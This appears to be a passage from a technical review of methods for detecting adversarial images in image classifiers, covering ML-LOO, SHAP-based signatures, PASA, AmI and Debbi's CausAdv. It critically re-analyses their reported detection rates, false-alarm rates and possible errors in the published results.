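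ML-LOO had the highest AUC in every column of the table, but not always the highest true-positive rate. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far a layer's values lie from those typical of each class. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, it caught 48% of Carlini–Wagner attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 33% for ML-LOO. It also caught 41% of images from JSMA, an attack that changes as few pixels as possible, compared with 12% for ML-LOO.

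To test the multi-layer version on high-confidence attacks against ResNet on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues trained it on adversarial images with mixed confidence levels. They set the confidence with c for Carlini–Wagner and ε for PGD.

| Confidence of the test images | Carlini–Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.711, 12% | 0.767, 9% |
| Mixed | 0.840, 25% | 0.953, 60% |
| High | 0.988, 87% | 0.996, 89% |

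The multi-layer version, ML-LOO, catches high-confidence attacks but misses many of the low-confidence ones that the basic test was designed for. It caught 86% of low-confidence Carlini–Wagner images after training on that attack, but only 12% after training on the mixture. The attack appears to be the same as in the previous table, because one rival detector has identical results in both. The rivals did worse on mixed-confidence Carlini–Wagner images, with AUCs of 0.65 or less.

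### Attacks missing from the training images

Someone running a detector may not have examples of the attack it will face. Yang and colleagues therefore trained ML-LOO only on Carlini–Wagner images and tested it on five other attacks, again with ResNet on CIFAR-10. These included DeepFool, which treats the classifier as linear at each step to find a small change that alters its prediction, and the Boundary attack, which needs only the classifier's predicted labels.

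| Attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on Carlini–Wagner only |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 0.997, 92% | 0.994, 82% |
| DeepFool | 0.994, 89% | 0.992, 72% |
| JSMA | 0.981, 46% | 0.984, 45% |
| PGD | 0.999, 96% | 0.879, 21% |
| FGSM | 0.997, 82% | 0.796, 4% |

When trained only on Carlini–Wagner images, ML-LOO detects images from Boundary, DeepFool and JSMA almost as well. All four attacks search for a change just large enough to alter the classification. ML-LOO mostly misses images from FGSM and PGD, which can change an image by up to a fixed amount and may push it well past the decision boundary. At a false-positive rate of 1%, ML-LOO caught 4% of the FGSM images, and two rival detectors caught more. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that detectors trained on one attack can detect unknown ones is therefore too strong for FGSM.

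### Signatures from the last layer

In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) use SHAP, software that approximates Shapley values, to score the neurons in the classifier's penultimate layer instead of the input pixels. Their CIFAR-10 classifier, ResNet-56, has 64 neurons in that layer. In the standard ResNet-56 design, each neuron's value is the average of one filter's feature map in the last convolutional layer, so the SHAP scores are close to importance scores for filters.

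SHAP gives each value a score for each of the ten classes, and the 640 scores form the image's signature. A small neural network learns to distinguish the signatures of clean and adversarial images. For CIFAR-10, the training signatures came from 19,463 clean images and 10,134 adversarial ones from a wide range of attacks.

One example from Fidel and colleagues, a photograph of a car that PGD altered so that the classifier labelled it a cat, suggests that attacks produce an unusual mix of causes. Its signature kept two of five rows that stand out in the signatures of ordinary cars and gained part of a pattern typical of cats. Fidel and colleagues call their interpretation of this image speculative. When they projected all the signatures into two dimensions, the clean images formed ten clusters, one per class, and the adversarial images formed an eleventh. This is better evidence of an unusual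 mix, because an attack that reproduced the cat pattern perfectly would put its images in the cat cluster.

The detector reached an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. Fidel and colleagues then left out one attack at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one left out. The AUC was 0.965 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on MNIST. But they defined an attack as a combination of a method and a distance measure, so when PGD with the Euclidean distance was left out, for example, training could still include PGD with the max-norm. The test therefore shows that the detector works on close variants of known attacks, but it is much weaker evidence that the detector would work on a new kind of attack. They report high true-positive rates for most attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, but give no results at 1%.

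It is unclear how much the Shapley values contribute. The logit of class k is a weighted sum of the 64 values, so the Shapley value of neuron j for that logit has a simple form:

score = wₖⱼ (hⱼ − h̄ⱼ),

where hⱼ is the neuron's value, h̄ⱼ is its average over reference images, and wₖⱼ is the weight that connects it to class k. If SHAP explains the logits, the ten scores for a neuron are just one number multiplied by ten fixed weights. A detector trained directly on the 64 values could then learn the same test. Fidel and colleagues don't report this comparison.

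### Thresholds learned from clean images

A detector that learned only from clean images would not favour any particular attack. The basic IQR test can work this way if its threshold is set to flag, say, 1% of clean images. In *PASA*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) tested this version with integrated gradients in place of masking. The average AUC was 0.90 on MNIST but only 0.51 and 0.61 on two CIFAR-10 networks, 0.65 on CIFAR-100, and 0.45 and 0.47 on two ImageNet networks. Yang and colleagues had found integrated gradients less effective than masking, so the basic test might have done better with masking, although masking every value of an ImageNet photograph would take 150,528 passes.

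Bhusal and colleagues propose a different test, which adds random noise to the image and checks how the classifier reacts. Let x be the image, x′ its noisy copy, Z the logits and IG the pixel scores from integrated gradients. PASA measures

prediction sensitivity = ‖Z(x′) − Z(x)‖₁,

attribution sensitivity = ‖IG(x′) − IG(x)‖₁,

where ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. It compares both with thresholds from 5,000 clean images. The paper gives two contradictory rules for combining them. One rejects an image that fails either test, while the other accepts an image that passes either.

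The direction of the effect depends on the data. On MNIST, noise changes the results for adversarial images more than for clean ones, but on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet it changes them less. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that clean colour photographs lie near decision boundaries, so noise easily affects them, while adversarial ones lie far from anything in the training data, where noise has little effect on the network's output. Although the detector's thresholds come from clean images alone, one needs some adversarial images to know which direction to test. Bhusal and colleagues also used adversarial images to find the noise level that detected attacks best.

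They tested PASA on 14 combinations of attack and strength. Its average AUC on colour photographs was between 0.79 and 0.93, but eight of the 14 combinations allow changes larger than the 16 grey levels that Kurakin and colleagues mostly stayed within. PASA did worse at ε = 8/255, the smallest strength. Each table cell again gives the AUC and the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

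| Network | FGSM | PGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.63, 19% | 0.74, 54% | 0.66, 35% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.87, 23% | 0.83, 13% | 0.75, 3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81, 10% | 0.60, 3% | 0.60, 4% |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.81, 11% | 0.98, 99% | 0.51, 27% |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.65, 4% | 0.97, 99% | 0.37, 15% |

On ImageNet, PASA detected nearly all the PGD images but few of the BIM ones, although the two attacks differ only in their starting points and number of steps. MagNet, a detector that checks how well a network trained on clean images can reconstruct the input, had ImageNet AUCs of 0.50 to 0.57 against PGD and 0.02 to 0.04 against BIM, so it rated almost every BIM image as less suspicious than the clean ones. The two sets of images may have been prepared differently, so the ImageNet results need an independent check.

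PASA also did poorly against attacks that limit the Euclidean distance, with an AUC of 0.59 against that form of PGD on CIFAR-10. Bhusal and colleagues think the changes to the image are too subtle to show up in integrated gradients.

Attribution sensitivity might seem to add nothing to prediction sensitivity. For a network with a single layer, Bhusal and colleagues show that integrated gradients give pixel value i the score

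IGᵢ = [F(x) − F(u)] × (xᵢ − uᵢ)wᵢ / Σₖ (xₖ − uₖ)wₖ,

where F is the output, u is the reference image and w holds the weights. The scores are shares of the total change in the output, so if noise changes the output, it changes the scores too. In deep networks, the two measures can differ. On ImageNet, using both worked much better than either alone. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, attribution sensitivity was almost as good alone as in combination, while on VGG16, prediction sensitivity was the better of the two.

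### Causal effects in a compressed layer

*When Causal Intervention Meets Adversarial Examples and Image Masking* (2019) uses Pearl's interventions more directly. It follows Harradon and colleagues in inserting an autoencoder into the classifier, which compresses a layer's values into a few features. The method sets one feature to zero and measures how the probability of a class changes, then averages over the values the feature can take:

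expected effect = Σₐ P(X = a | Z) × [P(y | do(X = 0), Z) − P(y | Z)].

X is the feature, a is one of its possible values, y is the class, and Z is the other evidence. Training the autoencoder doesn't require adversarial images.

In CheXNet, a chest X-ray classifier, one feature had an expected effect of 0.0138 on unaltered images. Four attacks reduced this effect to almost zero, but so did covering a random 10% of the image.

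| Change to the X-rays | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0138 |
| Random masking | −0.000012 |
| FGSM | −0.000006 |
| PGD | −0.000004 |
| BIM | 0.000043 |
| JSMA | 0.000078 |

Masking brought the effect closer to zero than BIM or JSMA did. So a threshold that flags those two attacks would also flag harmlessly masked X-rays, at least for this feature. The paper says that causal effects could be used to identify adversarial images, but it doesn't test detection or show how much the effect varies between clean images.

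### A detector with one setting per attack

AmI (*Attacks Meet Interpretability*), a 2018 detector for face recognition, first finds "witness" neurons, those linked to features that people recognise, such as eyes and noses. It then increases the values of the witness neurons, reduces those of other neurons, and flags the photograph if the label changes. The idea is that a correct label should depend on features a person would also use.

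Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, ran AmI again and found that its results depend on one setting, β. A witness neuron with value v gets the new value

v′ = 1.15v + (1 − exp(−(v − min) / (βσ)))v,

where min is the minimum value and σ the standard deviation of the witnesses' values. If v is two standard deviations above the minimum, the formula multiplies it by about 1.18 when β = 60, the default, and by 1.37 when β = 8.

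| Attack | Detection rate in the original paper | Ma and Ye, β = 60 | β needed to match the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, next target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, next target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

A user would have to know which attack to expect in order to choose β. Ma and Ye also point out that the original test set contained only adversarial images, so it couldn't measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged every image would have scored 100%.

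Their own data suggest that something close to this happens at low settings. They ran 6,705 Carlini–Wagner images through AmI with β = 5. It flagged all 1,320 that had fooled the classifier, but also 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that the classifier still labelled correctly. These were failed attacks rather than clean photographs, but they are false alarms under Ma and Ye's own definitions. They present the setting as a success because it detects three adversarial images that AmI had missed at β = 60.

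Ma and Ye found that results also varied with the operating system and the software framework, but they show this with at most six images per setup, too few to say how large the effect is.

### Training data and new attacks

The comparison below covers the adversarial images each of the six approaches needs and how well each handles attacks it has not seen. The tests used different networks and attacks, so the figures can't be used to rank the approaches.

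| Detector | Adversarial images needed | Results on other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic IQR test | None, if clean images set the threshold | Average AUC of 0.45 to 0.65 on colour photographs, with integrated gradients |
| ML-LOO | 1,000 | AUC of 0.80 to 0.99; 4% to 82% caught at a false-positive rate of 1% |
| SHAP signatures | 10,134 for CIFAR-10 | AUC of 0.965 on CIFAR-10, with related attacks still in training |
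| PASA | Some, to choose the noise | Average AUC of 0.79 to 0.93 on colour photographs; new attacks not tested separately |
| Causal effect | None | No detection trial |
| AmI | Some, to choose β for each attack | 19% to 66% caught at the default β |

Only the basic IQR test has detection results that didn't require training on adversarial images, and on colour photographs it was not much better than guessing. The best results on attacks left out of training come from detectors trained on similar attacks. A defender could train on as many attacks as possible, as Fidel and colleagues did, but would still depend on the next attack resembling one of them.

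*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee that does not depend on which attacks were in the training data. It applies to classifiers that take a vote among predictions made from different random subsets of the input's features. An attacker who changes a few features can affect only the votes of subsets that contain them. To change the label, those features have to influence many votes, so they also get high importance scores. The paper proves that a minimum number of them must appear among the most important features. This identifies altered features but does not determine whether an image is adversarial, since every image has some most important features. The guarantee also assumes a limit on how many features the attacker changes, while a max-norm attack can change every pixel.

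The detector in *FeatureLens* (2025) is a simple classifier trained on 51 measurements of the image itself, such as its frequencies, edges and textures. It doesn't use attributions or any of the image classifier's internal values. The paper reports high accuracy both on attacks seen in training and on attacks left out of it. If that result holds up, an attribution detector that also trains on adversarial images should have to outperform this kind of detector to justify the extra computation.

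## Detection from the causal scores of last-layer filters

Fidel and colleagues computed their signatures one step after the last convolutional layer and needed thousands of adversarial images to train a network to classify them. Debbi's method, CausAdv, scores the filters of the last convolutional layer directly and needs only clean photographs. It removes each filter in turn and checks whether the pattern of effects is normal for the predicted class. Debbi posted the paper in October 2024 and has since expanded the trials from 300 to 6,000 ImageNet photographs and from 100 to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The results of the smaller and larger ImageNet trials often conflict.

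### Four tests

Removing VGG16's 512 last-layer filters one at a time gives 512 CIs for a photograph, each the fall in the predicted class's probability without that filter. This list is the image's CI vector. Debbi compares it with the CI vector of a prototype image, which is the photograph that the same network assigns to that class with the highest confidence. ImageNet has 1,000 prototypes, one per class, and scoring them takes 512,000 removals, but only once. There are four tests:

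1. No causal filters: flag the image if no filter, or only a very small number, has a CI above zero.
2. Low correlation: flag the image if its CI vector correlates poorly with that of the predicted class's prototype.
3. Too few zeros: flag the image if fewer than n filters have a CI of exactly zero.
4. Too few shared filters: take the n filters with the highest CIs for the image and the m filters with the highest CIs for the prototype, and flag the image unless its n filters are among the prototype's m.

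The second and fourth tests assume that photographs of one class depend on mostly the same filters. The third assumes that an attack uses filters that normally have no effect on the class. As printed, Debbi's formula for the fourth test flags images that share filters, but the results make sense only if the test flags images that don't.

The second test uses Pearson's correlation coefficient. If aₖ is the CI of filter k for the image, bₖ is its CI for the prototype, and ā and b̄ are the averages over all the filters, then

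ρ = Σₖ (aₖ − ā)(bₖ − b̄) / √( Σₖ (aₖ − ā)² × Σₖ (bₖ − b̄)² ).

The coefficient ρ is 1 if one vector is a scaled copy of the other. This is an advantage because high confidence shrinks all of an image's CIs together, and shrinking every CI by the same factor doesn't change ρ. It comes closer than the other three tests to measuring only the filters' relative importance. If every CI is zero, ρ is undefined, and Debbi counts the image as failing.

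A single prototype is a weak reference for a class because photographs of the same kind of object differ in angle, background and the number of objects shown, and the one the classifier labels most confidently may be unusual. Scoring many clean photographs of the class and averaging the results would need more filter removals, but would also show how much the scores normally vary.

For ImageNet, Debbi used VGG16 and attacks with an ε of 8 out of 255. For CIFAR-10, he used a modified VGG16 with 93.15% accuracy. He raised ε to 24 for this dataset because the model too often still predicted the true label under weaker attacks. This is 50% above the limit of 16 that Kurakin and colleagues mostly stayed within.

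### Correlation with the prototype

On ImageNet, Debbi correlates each CI vector with all 1,000 prototypes and passes the image if the predicted class is among the five best matches. Of the 6,000 clean photographs 4,211 pass, so the test flags the other 1,789, or 29.8%. It flags 91.4% of the targeted FGSM images. Debbi doesn't calculate how many alarms would be right, but the base-rate formula gives it. If 1 input in 100 is adversarial, the share is

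0.01 × 0.914 / (0.01 × 0.914 + 0.99 × 0.298) = 0.03.

About 97% of alarms would therefore be false. For at least half of the alarms to be correct, the test could flag no more than 0.9% of clean photographs.

Some of these false alarms occur because VGG16 misclassifies a clean photograph, so the test compares it with the prototype of the wrong class. In the smaller trial, the test flagged 131 of 300 clean photographs, and Debbi points out that VGG16 had misclassified 64 of those 131. It had classified the other 67 correctly. Since VGG16 classified at most 236 of the 300 photographs correctly, the test flagged at least 28% of the photographs it got right.

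The next table compares the two trials. The percentages for the smaller one follow from Debbi's counts of images that passed.

| Images | Share flagged, 300 photographs | Share flagged, 6,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.7% | 29.8% |
| FGSM, targeted | 100% | 91.4% |
| PGD, targeted | 51.7% | 85.8% |
| FGSM, untargeted | 47.0% | 81.7% |
| PGD, untargeted | 39.0% | 82.8% |

With 300 photographs, each figure could be off by about six points, so chance doesn't explain these differences, and something in the procedure or the choice of photographs must have changed. In the smaller trial, the test was useless against untargeted PGD, whose images passed more often than clean ones did. Debbi's later discussion lists PGD among the attacks that resist the tests at this strength, which fits the first column much better than the second.

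The smaller trial also gives evidence on whether adversarial images reach their label through an unusual mix of filters. For untargeted FGSM, the wrong class was among the five best matches for 53% of the images, compared with 0.5% for a class picked at random. So in most cases the filters behind the wrong label were largely those that support that class in a real photograph. An untargeted attack may only turn one breed of dog into another, and two breeds probably share many filters. Targeted FGSM pushes towards a randomly chosen class, often with low confidence, and none of its 300 images matched. Even in the larger trial, 18% of the untargeted FGSM images passed, and failed attacks can account for at most about a third of those.

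### Filters shared with the prototype

With n = 3 and m = 10, the fourth test passes 1,400 of the 6,000 clean photographs and only 13 of the untargeted FGSM images. With n = 5 and m = 20, it passes 1,675 clean photographs and 24 FGSM images. The contrast between clean and adversarial images is very large, as Debbi emphasises, but the test still flags 77% of clean photographs at the first setting and 72% at the second. If 1 input in 100 is adversarial, about 1.3% of the alarms at the first setting would be correct, compared with 1% if alarms were raised at random.

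The test apparently requires all three filters to match, not just one. Three filters chosen at random from 512 would include at least one of ten given filters about 5.8% of the time. If one match were enough, about 345 of the 6,000 FGSM images should therefore pass by chance, but only 13 did.

Such a strict test is more useful for clearing images than for flagging them. A clean photograph is about 108 times as likely to pass as an untargeted FGSM image. If 1 input in 100 is adversarial, only about 1 in 11,000 of the images that pass would be adversarial. A system could accept those images immediately and spend more computation on the rest, but it would accept fewer than a quarter of the clean images this way. The results also differed between the trials here. At the first setting, 164 of 300 clean photographs (55%) passed in the smaller trial, compared with 23% in the larger one.

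### Zero scores on CIFAR-10

Debbi found the third test promising only on CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage of images flagged in the smaller trial, calculated from the number that passed. The trial used 100 images of each kind, so each figure could be off by up to ten percentage points.

| Images | Correlation below 0.5 | 5 zeros or fewer | 10 zeros or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 35% | 35% | 64% |
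| FGSM, targeted | 89% | 94% | 99% |
| PGD, targeted | 92% | 87% | 93% |
| BIM, targeted | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| FGSM, untargeted | 75% | 94% | 97% |
| PGD, untargeted | 73% | 99% | 100% |
| BIM, untargeted | 80% | 99% | 100% |

Counting zeros detects the untargeted attacks better than correlation does, but both methods wrongly flag about a third of clean images. If 1 input in 100 were an attack, fewer than 3% of the flagged images would be adversarial.

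One possible reason for a CI of exactly zero is that the filter does not activate on the image, so removing it changes nothing. This probably explains why the test fails on ImageNet, where Debbi found very many zeros in both clean and adversarial images. Counting the empty feature maps would be an easy way to check this.

A zero can also be a rounding error. Single precision stores probabilities just below 1 in steps of about 0.00000006. When the predicted class has a probability of 0.9999, a filter has to shift the margin by about 0.0006 to move the stored probability by one step. At a probability of 0.6, a shift of 0.00000025 is enough. A more confident prediction will therefore have more zeros even if the filters shift the margin by the same amounts. An accurate CIFAR-10 classifier is probably very confident on most clean images and less so on many adversarial ones, so the third test may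 largely measure confidence. Debbi interprets the zeros as filters that are irrelevant to the class and that the attack has put to use, and both explanations could be true.

### The comparison with other methods

Debbi compares CausAdv with four other defences on the 6,000 attacked ImageNet photographs and reports that CausAdv does far better than all of them. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colours, and spatial smoothing blurs the image slightly. Gaussian data augmentation adds noisy copies to the training data, and CutMix pastes patches of one training image into another. The table compares CutMix and CausAdv by the share of images on which each attack failed, which is 100% minus the success rate Debbi reports.

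| Attack | Attack failed | CutMix score | CausAdv score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, targeted | 8.62% | 8.61% | 91.43% |
| PGD, targeted | 7.37% | 7.36% | 85.75% |
| BIM, targeted | 6.85% | 6.85% | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner, targeted | 66.80% | 0% | 33.86% |
| FGSM, untargeted | 6.45% | 6.45% | 81.68% |
| PGD, untargeted | 10.48% | 10.48% | 82.80% |
| BIM, untargeted | 3.60% | 2.58% | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner, untargeted | 63.77% | 0% | 31.70% |
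| Square | 42.48% | 0% | 42.44% |

Debbi calls all these scores true-positive rates, but says in the text that the other methods mostly fail to "recover the correct classes". Recovering the right label is a different and much harder task than flagging an image as adversarial. In five of the nine rows, CutMix's score matches the share of failed attacks to within about one image. It seems that CutMix changed nothing, and that its score counts the images that kept the right label because the attack failed.

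Feature squeezing can also be used as a detector, which Debbi describes elsewhere in the paper. The detector compares the classifier's output before and after the image is squeezed, and flags the image if the outputs differ by more than a threshold. A fair comparison would have used this detector and reported how many clean photographs each method flags.

The match with CutMix also suggests that Debbi counts an attack as successful whenever the image loses its true label, even if the attack targeted one particular class, because a failure is an image that keeps its true label. Photographs that VGG16 misclassifies without any attack would then count as successes too. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) reports an accuracy of 70.5% for VGG16 on ImageNet, so an attack that did nothing would succeed on about 29.5% of a random sample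 of photographs. The targeted Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded 33.2% of the time, so it may have fooled VGG16 on only a few hundred of the 6,000 photographs. It was probably set up badly, since Ozbulak and colleagues used the same attack to make ResNet-50 assign wrong labels with nearly full confidence.

Another problem with the Carlini–Wagner score is that the comparison table may give the pass rate as the detection rate. The table lists a detection rate of 33.86%, but in the correlation test results, that is the percentage of targeted images that pass (2,032 of 6,000). If that count is right, the true detection rate is 66.1%.

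That would be surprising, though, because the test would have flagged at least 49% of the attacked images that VGG16 still classified correctly, compared with 30% of clean photographs. It would have flagged 3,968 images, of which at most 1,992 had a wrong label, so at least 1,976 would have come from the 4,008 classified correctly. Debbi attributes the low score to these weak attacks leaving images that look much like clean ones, which fits better if the 2,032 images are the ones flagged. The detector would then flag 33.9% of the attacked images and 29.8% of the clean ones, making it nearly useless against this attack. Square's score matches neither its pass rate nor its detection rate in the correlation test. It is within 0.04 points of the share of failed attacks, which may be a coincidence. Running the code Debbi has published could settle these questions.

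Counting failed attacks can also make the detector look worse than it is. For targeted FGSM, 514 images pass the correlation test, and 517 never fooled VGG16. If these are mostly the same images, the test caught nearly every image that did fool VGG16. Separate results for successful and failed attacks would show whether they are.

### Why BIM leaves no causal filters

CausAdv's best result is against BIM on ImageNet. Every BIM image, targeted or untargeted, fails the first test because none of the 512 filters has a CI above zero for that image. Debbi concludes that BIM images lack causal features.

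This can't be literally true, because VGG16 computes its logits from those 512 feature maps, so some of them must produce the label. Saturation is a more likely cause, although Debbi doesn't test for it. As in the panda example, every CI rounds to zero once the predicted probability is close enough to 1. If the attack has raised the margin to 30, removing a filter that adds 3 still leaves 27, and the stored probability stays at exactly 1.

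BIM easily overshoots in this way because it keeps taking steps after the label has changed. Ozbulak and colleagues ran BIM on ResNet-50 for 100 steps and averaged the results over 1,000 images. Confidence in the wrong label reached 100% within a few steps, but its logit kept rising. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) prove in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* that limited precision must have this effect. They show three altered photographs of an arctic fox that ResNet-50 labels "radio" with a confidence of 1, although the logits for "radio" are about 100, 500 and 4,000.

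Debbi's other results mostly fit this explanation. When ε is doubled to 16, PGD images also have CIs of nearly zero, and the first test detects all of them. FGSM takes only one step, so it has little chance to overshoot, and its untargeted images have low confidence and many non-zero CIs. BIM and PGD are almost the same attack, so the difference between their results at ε = 8 may come from the number or size of the steps. On CIFAR-10, all the untargeted BIM images and at least 94 of the 100 targeted ones had no more than ten zero CIs, so at most 6 images could have had all their CIs at zero. The perfect score on ImageNet therefore does not hold for BIM in general.

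Surprisingly, the first test also flagged the 6.85% of photographs (about 411) on which targeted BIM failed. An attack that pushes an image away from its true class should not leave the network completely certain of that class. The BIM images may have been prepared incorrectly, and BIM images also behaved strangely in Bhusal and colleagues' ImageNet trial.

Recording the fall in the logit margin instead of the probability would test whether saturation causes the zero scores. If it does, the filters of BIM images will have clearly non-zero scores on that scale; otherwise, the problem lies elsewhere. The check needs no extra passes, because the network already computes the logits. Non-zero scores would also make the correlation test possible for BIM images, which is needed to tell whether their mix of filters is unusual.

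The first test may still be a good detector of attacks that overshoot. Debbi found at least one causal filter in each of the 1,000 ImageNet prototypes. These are the photographs classified with the highest confidence in each class, so they should be the clean images most likely to have no causal filters. With no false alarms in 1,000 cases, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.3%. If the rate is no higher for ordinary photographs and the test catches every attack, then at 1 attack in 100 inputs at least 77% of its alarms would be correct, far more than for any of the other three tests.

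Overshooting may be detectable without removing any filters. Ozbulak and colleagues flag an image if its largest logit exceeds a threshold for the predicted class,

T = Q(0.75) + k × IQR,

where the quartiles come from the logits of correctly classified training photographs. With k = 3, the threshold flagged 0.03% of genuine ImageNet photographs on VGG16, and with k = 4.6 it flagged none. The test takes one pass, compared with CausAdv's 512 removals.

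It is uncertain whether the method would catch Debbi's BIM images. Ozbulak and colleagues say it covers 75% of the adversarial space for VGG16, but this figure is the part of the logit range above the threshold, not a share of images. The "radio" images could be changed without limit. Genuine photographs reach logits of about 52 on ResNet-50, so an image with a margin of 30 could still have a logit in the normal range. In that case, a threshold on the margin would work better.

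Both tests can fail if the attacker controls the classifier's confidence. Ozbulak and colleagues also made images that raise the logits of two wrong classes together. The two classes then split the probability, so the predicted class stays at around 0.6 however large the logits become. Removing a filter that supports only one of the two classes would change that probability, so such an image could have causal filters and pass CausAdv's first test. Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can evade their logit threshold by keeping the logits below it.

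### Judging heat maps by eye

Debbi also proposes that people check a suspicious image by looking at a heat map, made by ranking the prototype's causal filters by CI and applying the scores to the image's feature maps. The map should highlight the parts of the object that matter for the class if the photograph is clean, but nothing sensible if the image is adversarial, because the picture doesn't contain the labelled object. Debbi's earlier CexCNN made similar heat maps, but not for detection.

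CausAdv takes its weights from the prototype, so an attacker can change the feature maps but not the weights. Grad-CAM, by contrast, calculates its weights from the attacked image. Debbi infers that the CausAdv maps are more robust.

The evidence consists of example pictures. For every attack shown, the maps of clean photographs cover the object and those of adversarial images look meaningless. Debbi reports no measured accuracy, such as how often people could tell the two kinds of image apart without being told which were adversarial. Clean photographs that VGG16 misclassifies would presumably produce meaningless maps too, since they don't show the predicted object either.

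The check also seems unnecessary for everyday photographs, because anyone who can see that a heat map for "ostrich" doesn't fall on an ostrich can also see that the picture shows a panda. It might help when the viewer can't easily judge the label, as with medical scans, but the map would then be harder to judge too.

### Training on a causal model instead

Other researchers have used causal models to build classifiers that are harder to fool. One of these methods, by Zhang and colleagues (2022), has a confusingly similar name, CausalAdv. According to Debbi, they draw a causal graph of how adversarial images arise, with variables for the image's content, its style, the label and the attacker's intervention. They find that attacks exploit a spurious correlation between style and label, so their training method tries to remove the difference between the distributions of natural and adversarial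 images.

Tang and colleagues (2021), who proposed CiiV, also attribute adversarial vulnerability to misleading correlations, which they think come from confounders, hidden factors that influence both the image and the label. CiiV uses an instrumental variable, a standard tool in economics for estimating a causal effect when confounders are present. It also adds a term to the training objective that penalises the network for relying on the confounders. Debbi reports that CiiV achieved notable robustness on CIFAR-10, but objects that neither method has results on a dataset as large as ImageNet.

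Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, extend Zhang and colleagues' approach. Their classifier is generative, which means that it estimates how likely each class would be to produce the image and then applies Bayes' theorem:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x).

In their causal graph, the image x depends on the class y, a possible adversarial change m and all other factors z. They train the network on clean images only, with m set to zero, and the network estimates m when it classifies a new image. Its input is the image and features from an ordinary VGG network.

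On CIFAR-10, this classifier was over 80% accurate against PGD at ε = 0.05 and about 50% accurate at ε = 0.1, while an ordinary VGG16 fell below 20% at an ε below 0.05. Zhao and colleagues limit PGD by Euclidean distance, so these values of ε are not comparable with Debbi's. The classifier draws random values for each prediction, which can hide the direction that a gradient-based attack needs and make the defence look stronger than it is.

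## Detection from critical neurons and paths through the network

CausAdv scores the filters in a single layer one at a time. An attack could keep every score in that layer within its normal range and still produce an unusual combination of activity across layers. Several detectors therefore examine groups of neurons, ranging from a few that respond to parts of a face to a graph of all the active neurons in the network. Most only record activations, so the unusual pattern they detect may not be what caused the wrong label.

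### Neurons that follow one part of a face

*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) introduced AmI, the face-recognition detector whose settings Ma and Ye later examined. An adversarial photograph of an actress leaves her eyes, nose and mouth almost unchanged, so Tao and colleagues infer that the wrong name comes from neurons that respond to something other than these features. They worked with VGG-Face, which has the same 13 convolutional layers as VGG16, and treated each filter in those layers as one neuron.

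AmI first finds the "witness" neurons of four attributes: the left eye, the right eye, the nose and the mouth. For the nose, it works as follows:

1. Substitution: paste other people's noses into a photograph. In each layer, keep the neurons whose values change by more than the median change.
2. Preservation: paste the nose from the photograph into pictures of other people. Keep the neurons whose values differ from those for the original photograph by no more than the median difference.
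3. Intersection: keep only the neurons that pass both tests.

Tao and colleagues repeat this for ten photographs and take a majority vote. The vote matters because about half of a layer's neurons pass each test, so if the tests were independent, a quarter would pass both on any one photograph. After the vote, each attribute had at most 19 witnesses in any layer, and the two fully connected layers, each with 4,096 neurons, had none.

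The two tests exclude different neurons. A neuron that responds to skin colour anywhere in the picture may pass the substitution test, because replacing the nose also replaces its skin. It should fail the preservation test, because its value also changes when the rest of the face changes. A neuron that rarely changes passes the preservation test but fails the substitution test. Tao and colleagues want a change in the neuron to imply a change in the nose. They can't test this directly, so they test the equivalent statement that an unchanged nose implies an unchanged neuron.

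They replace the nose instead of covering it with a black rectangle because they would otherwise find neurons that detect whether there is a nose, and the presence of a nose doesn't help to identify anyone. As with removing filters, the choice of replacement determines what the experiment measures.

These steps change the picture and only observe the neurons, so they show what the witnesses respond to but not whether the label depends on them. Tao and colleagues checked the witnesses by training a small model to tell from their values whether an attribute was present. It was right for 94% to 99% of test photographs from the dataset used for training, compared with 83% to 96% for a model that used all 4,096 values of a late layer. But a probe like this can find information that the network never uses.

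### Running an altered copy of the network

AmI intervenes on the neurons only when it tests a photograph, by comparing the network's label with that of an altered copy. The copy strengthens the witnesses by the formula given earlier and reduces every other neuron whose value v is above the witnesses' average μ in that layer:

v′ = exp(−(v − μ) / (100σ)) × v,

where σ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' values. This is a mild change. A value three standard deviations above the average shrinks by only 3%.

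In pooling layers, the copy also crops the edges of non-witness neurons' feature maps and stretches what is left back to the original size. This may matter more than the previous change. For example, it crops a 28 by 28 map to the central 24 by 24 values and enlarges the result to 28 by 28, which magnifies the pattern by about a sixth.

Tao and colleagues tested seven attacks, five of them with two choices of target, using 100 adversarial photographs for each. They compared AmI with the feature-squeezing detector. The detection rates below are averages over the 12 tests.

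| Detector | Clean photographs flagged | Adversarial photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AmI | 9.91% | 94% |
| AmI, witnesses from substitution only | 20.41% | 95% |
| AmI, witnesses from preservation only | 30.61% | 90% |
| AmI, without the nose witnesses | 27.41% | 93% |
| AmI, only weakening other neurons | 7.87% | 89% |
| AmI, only strengthening witnesses | 2.33% | 58% |
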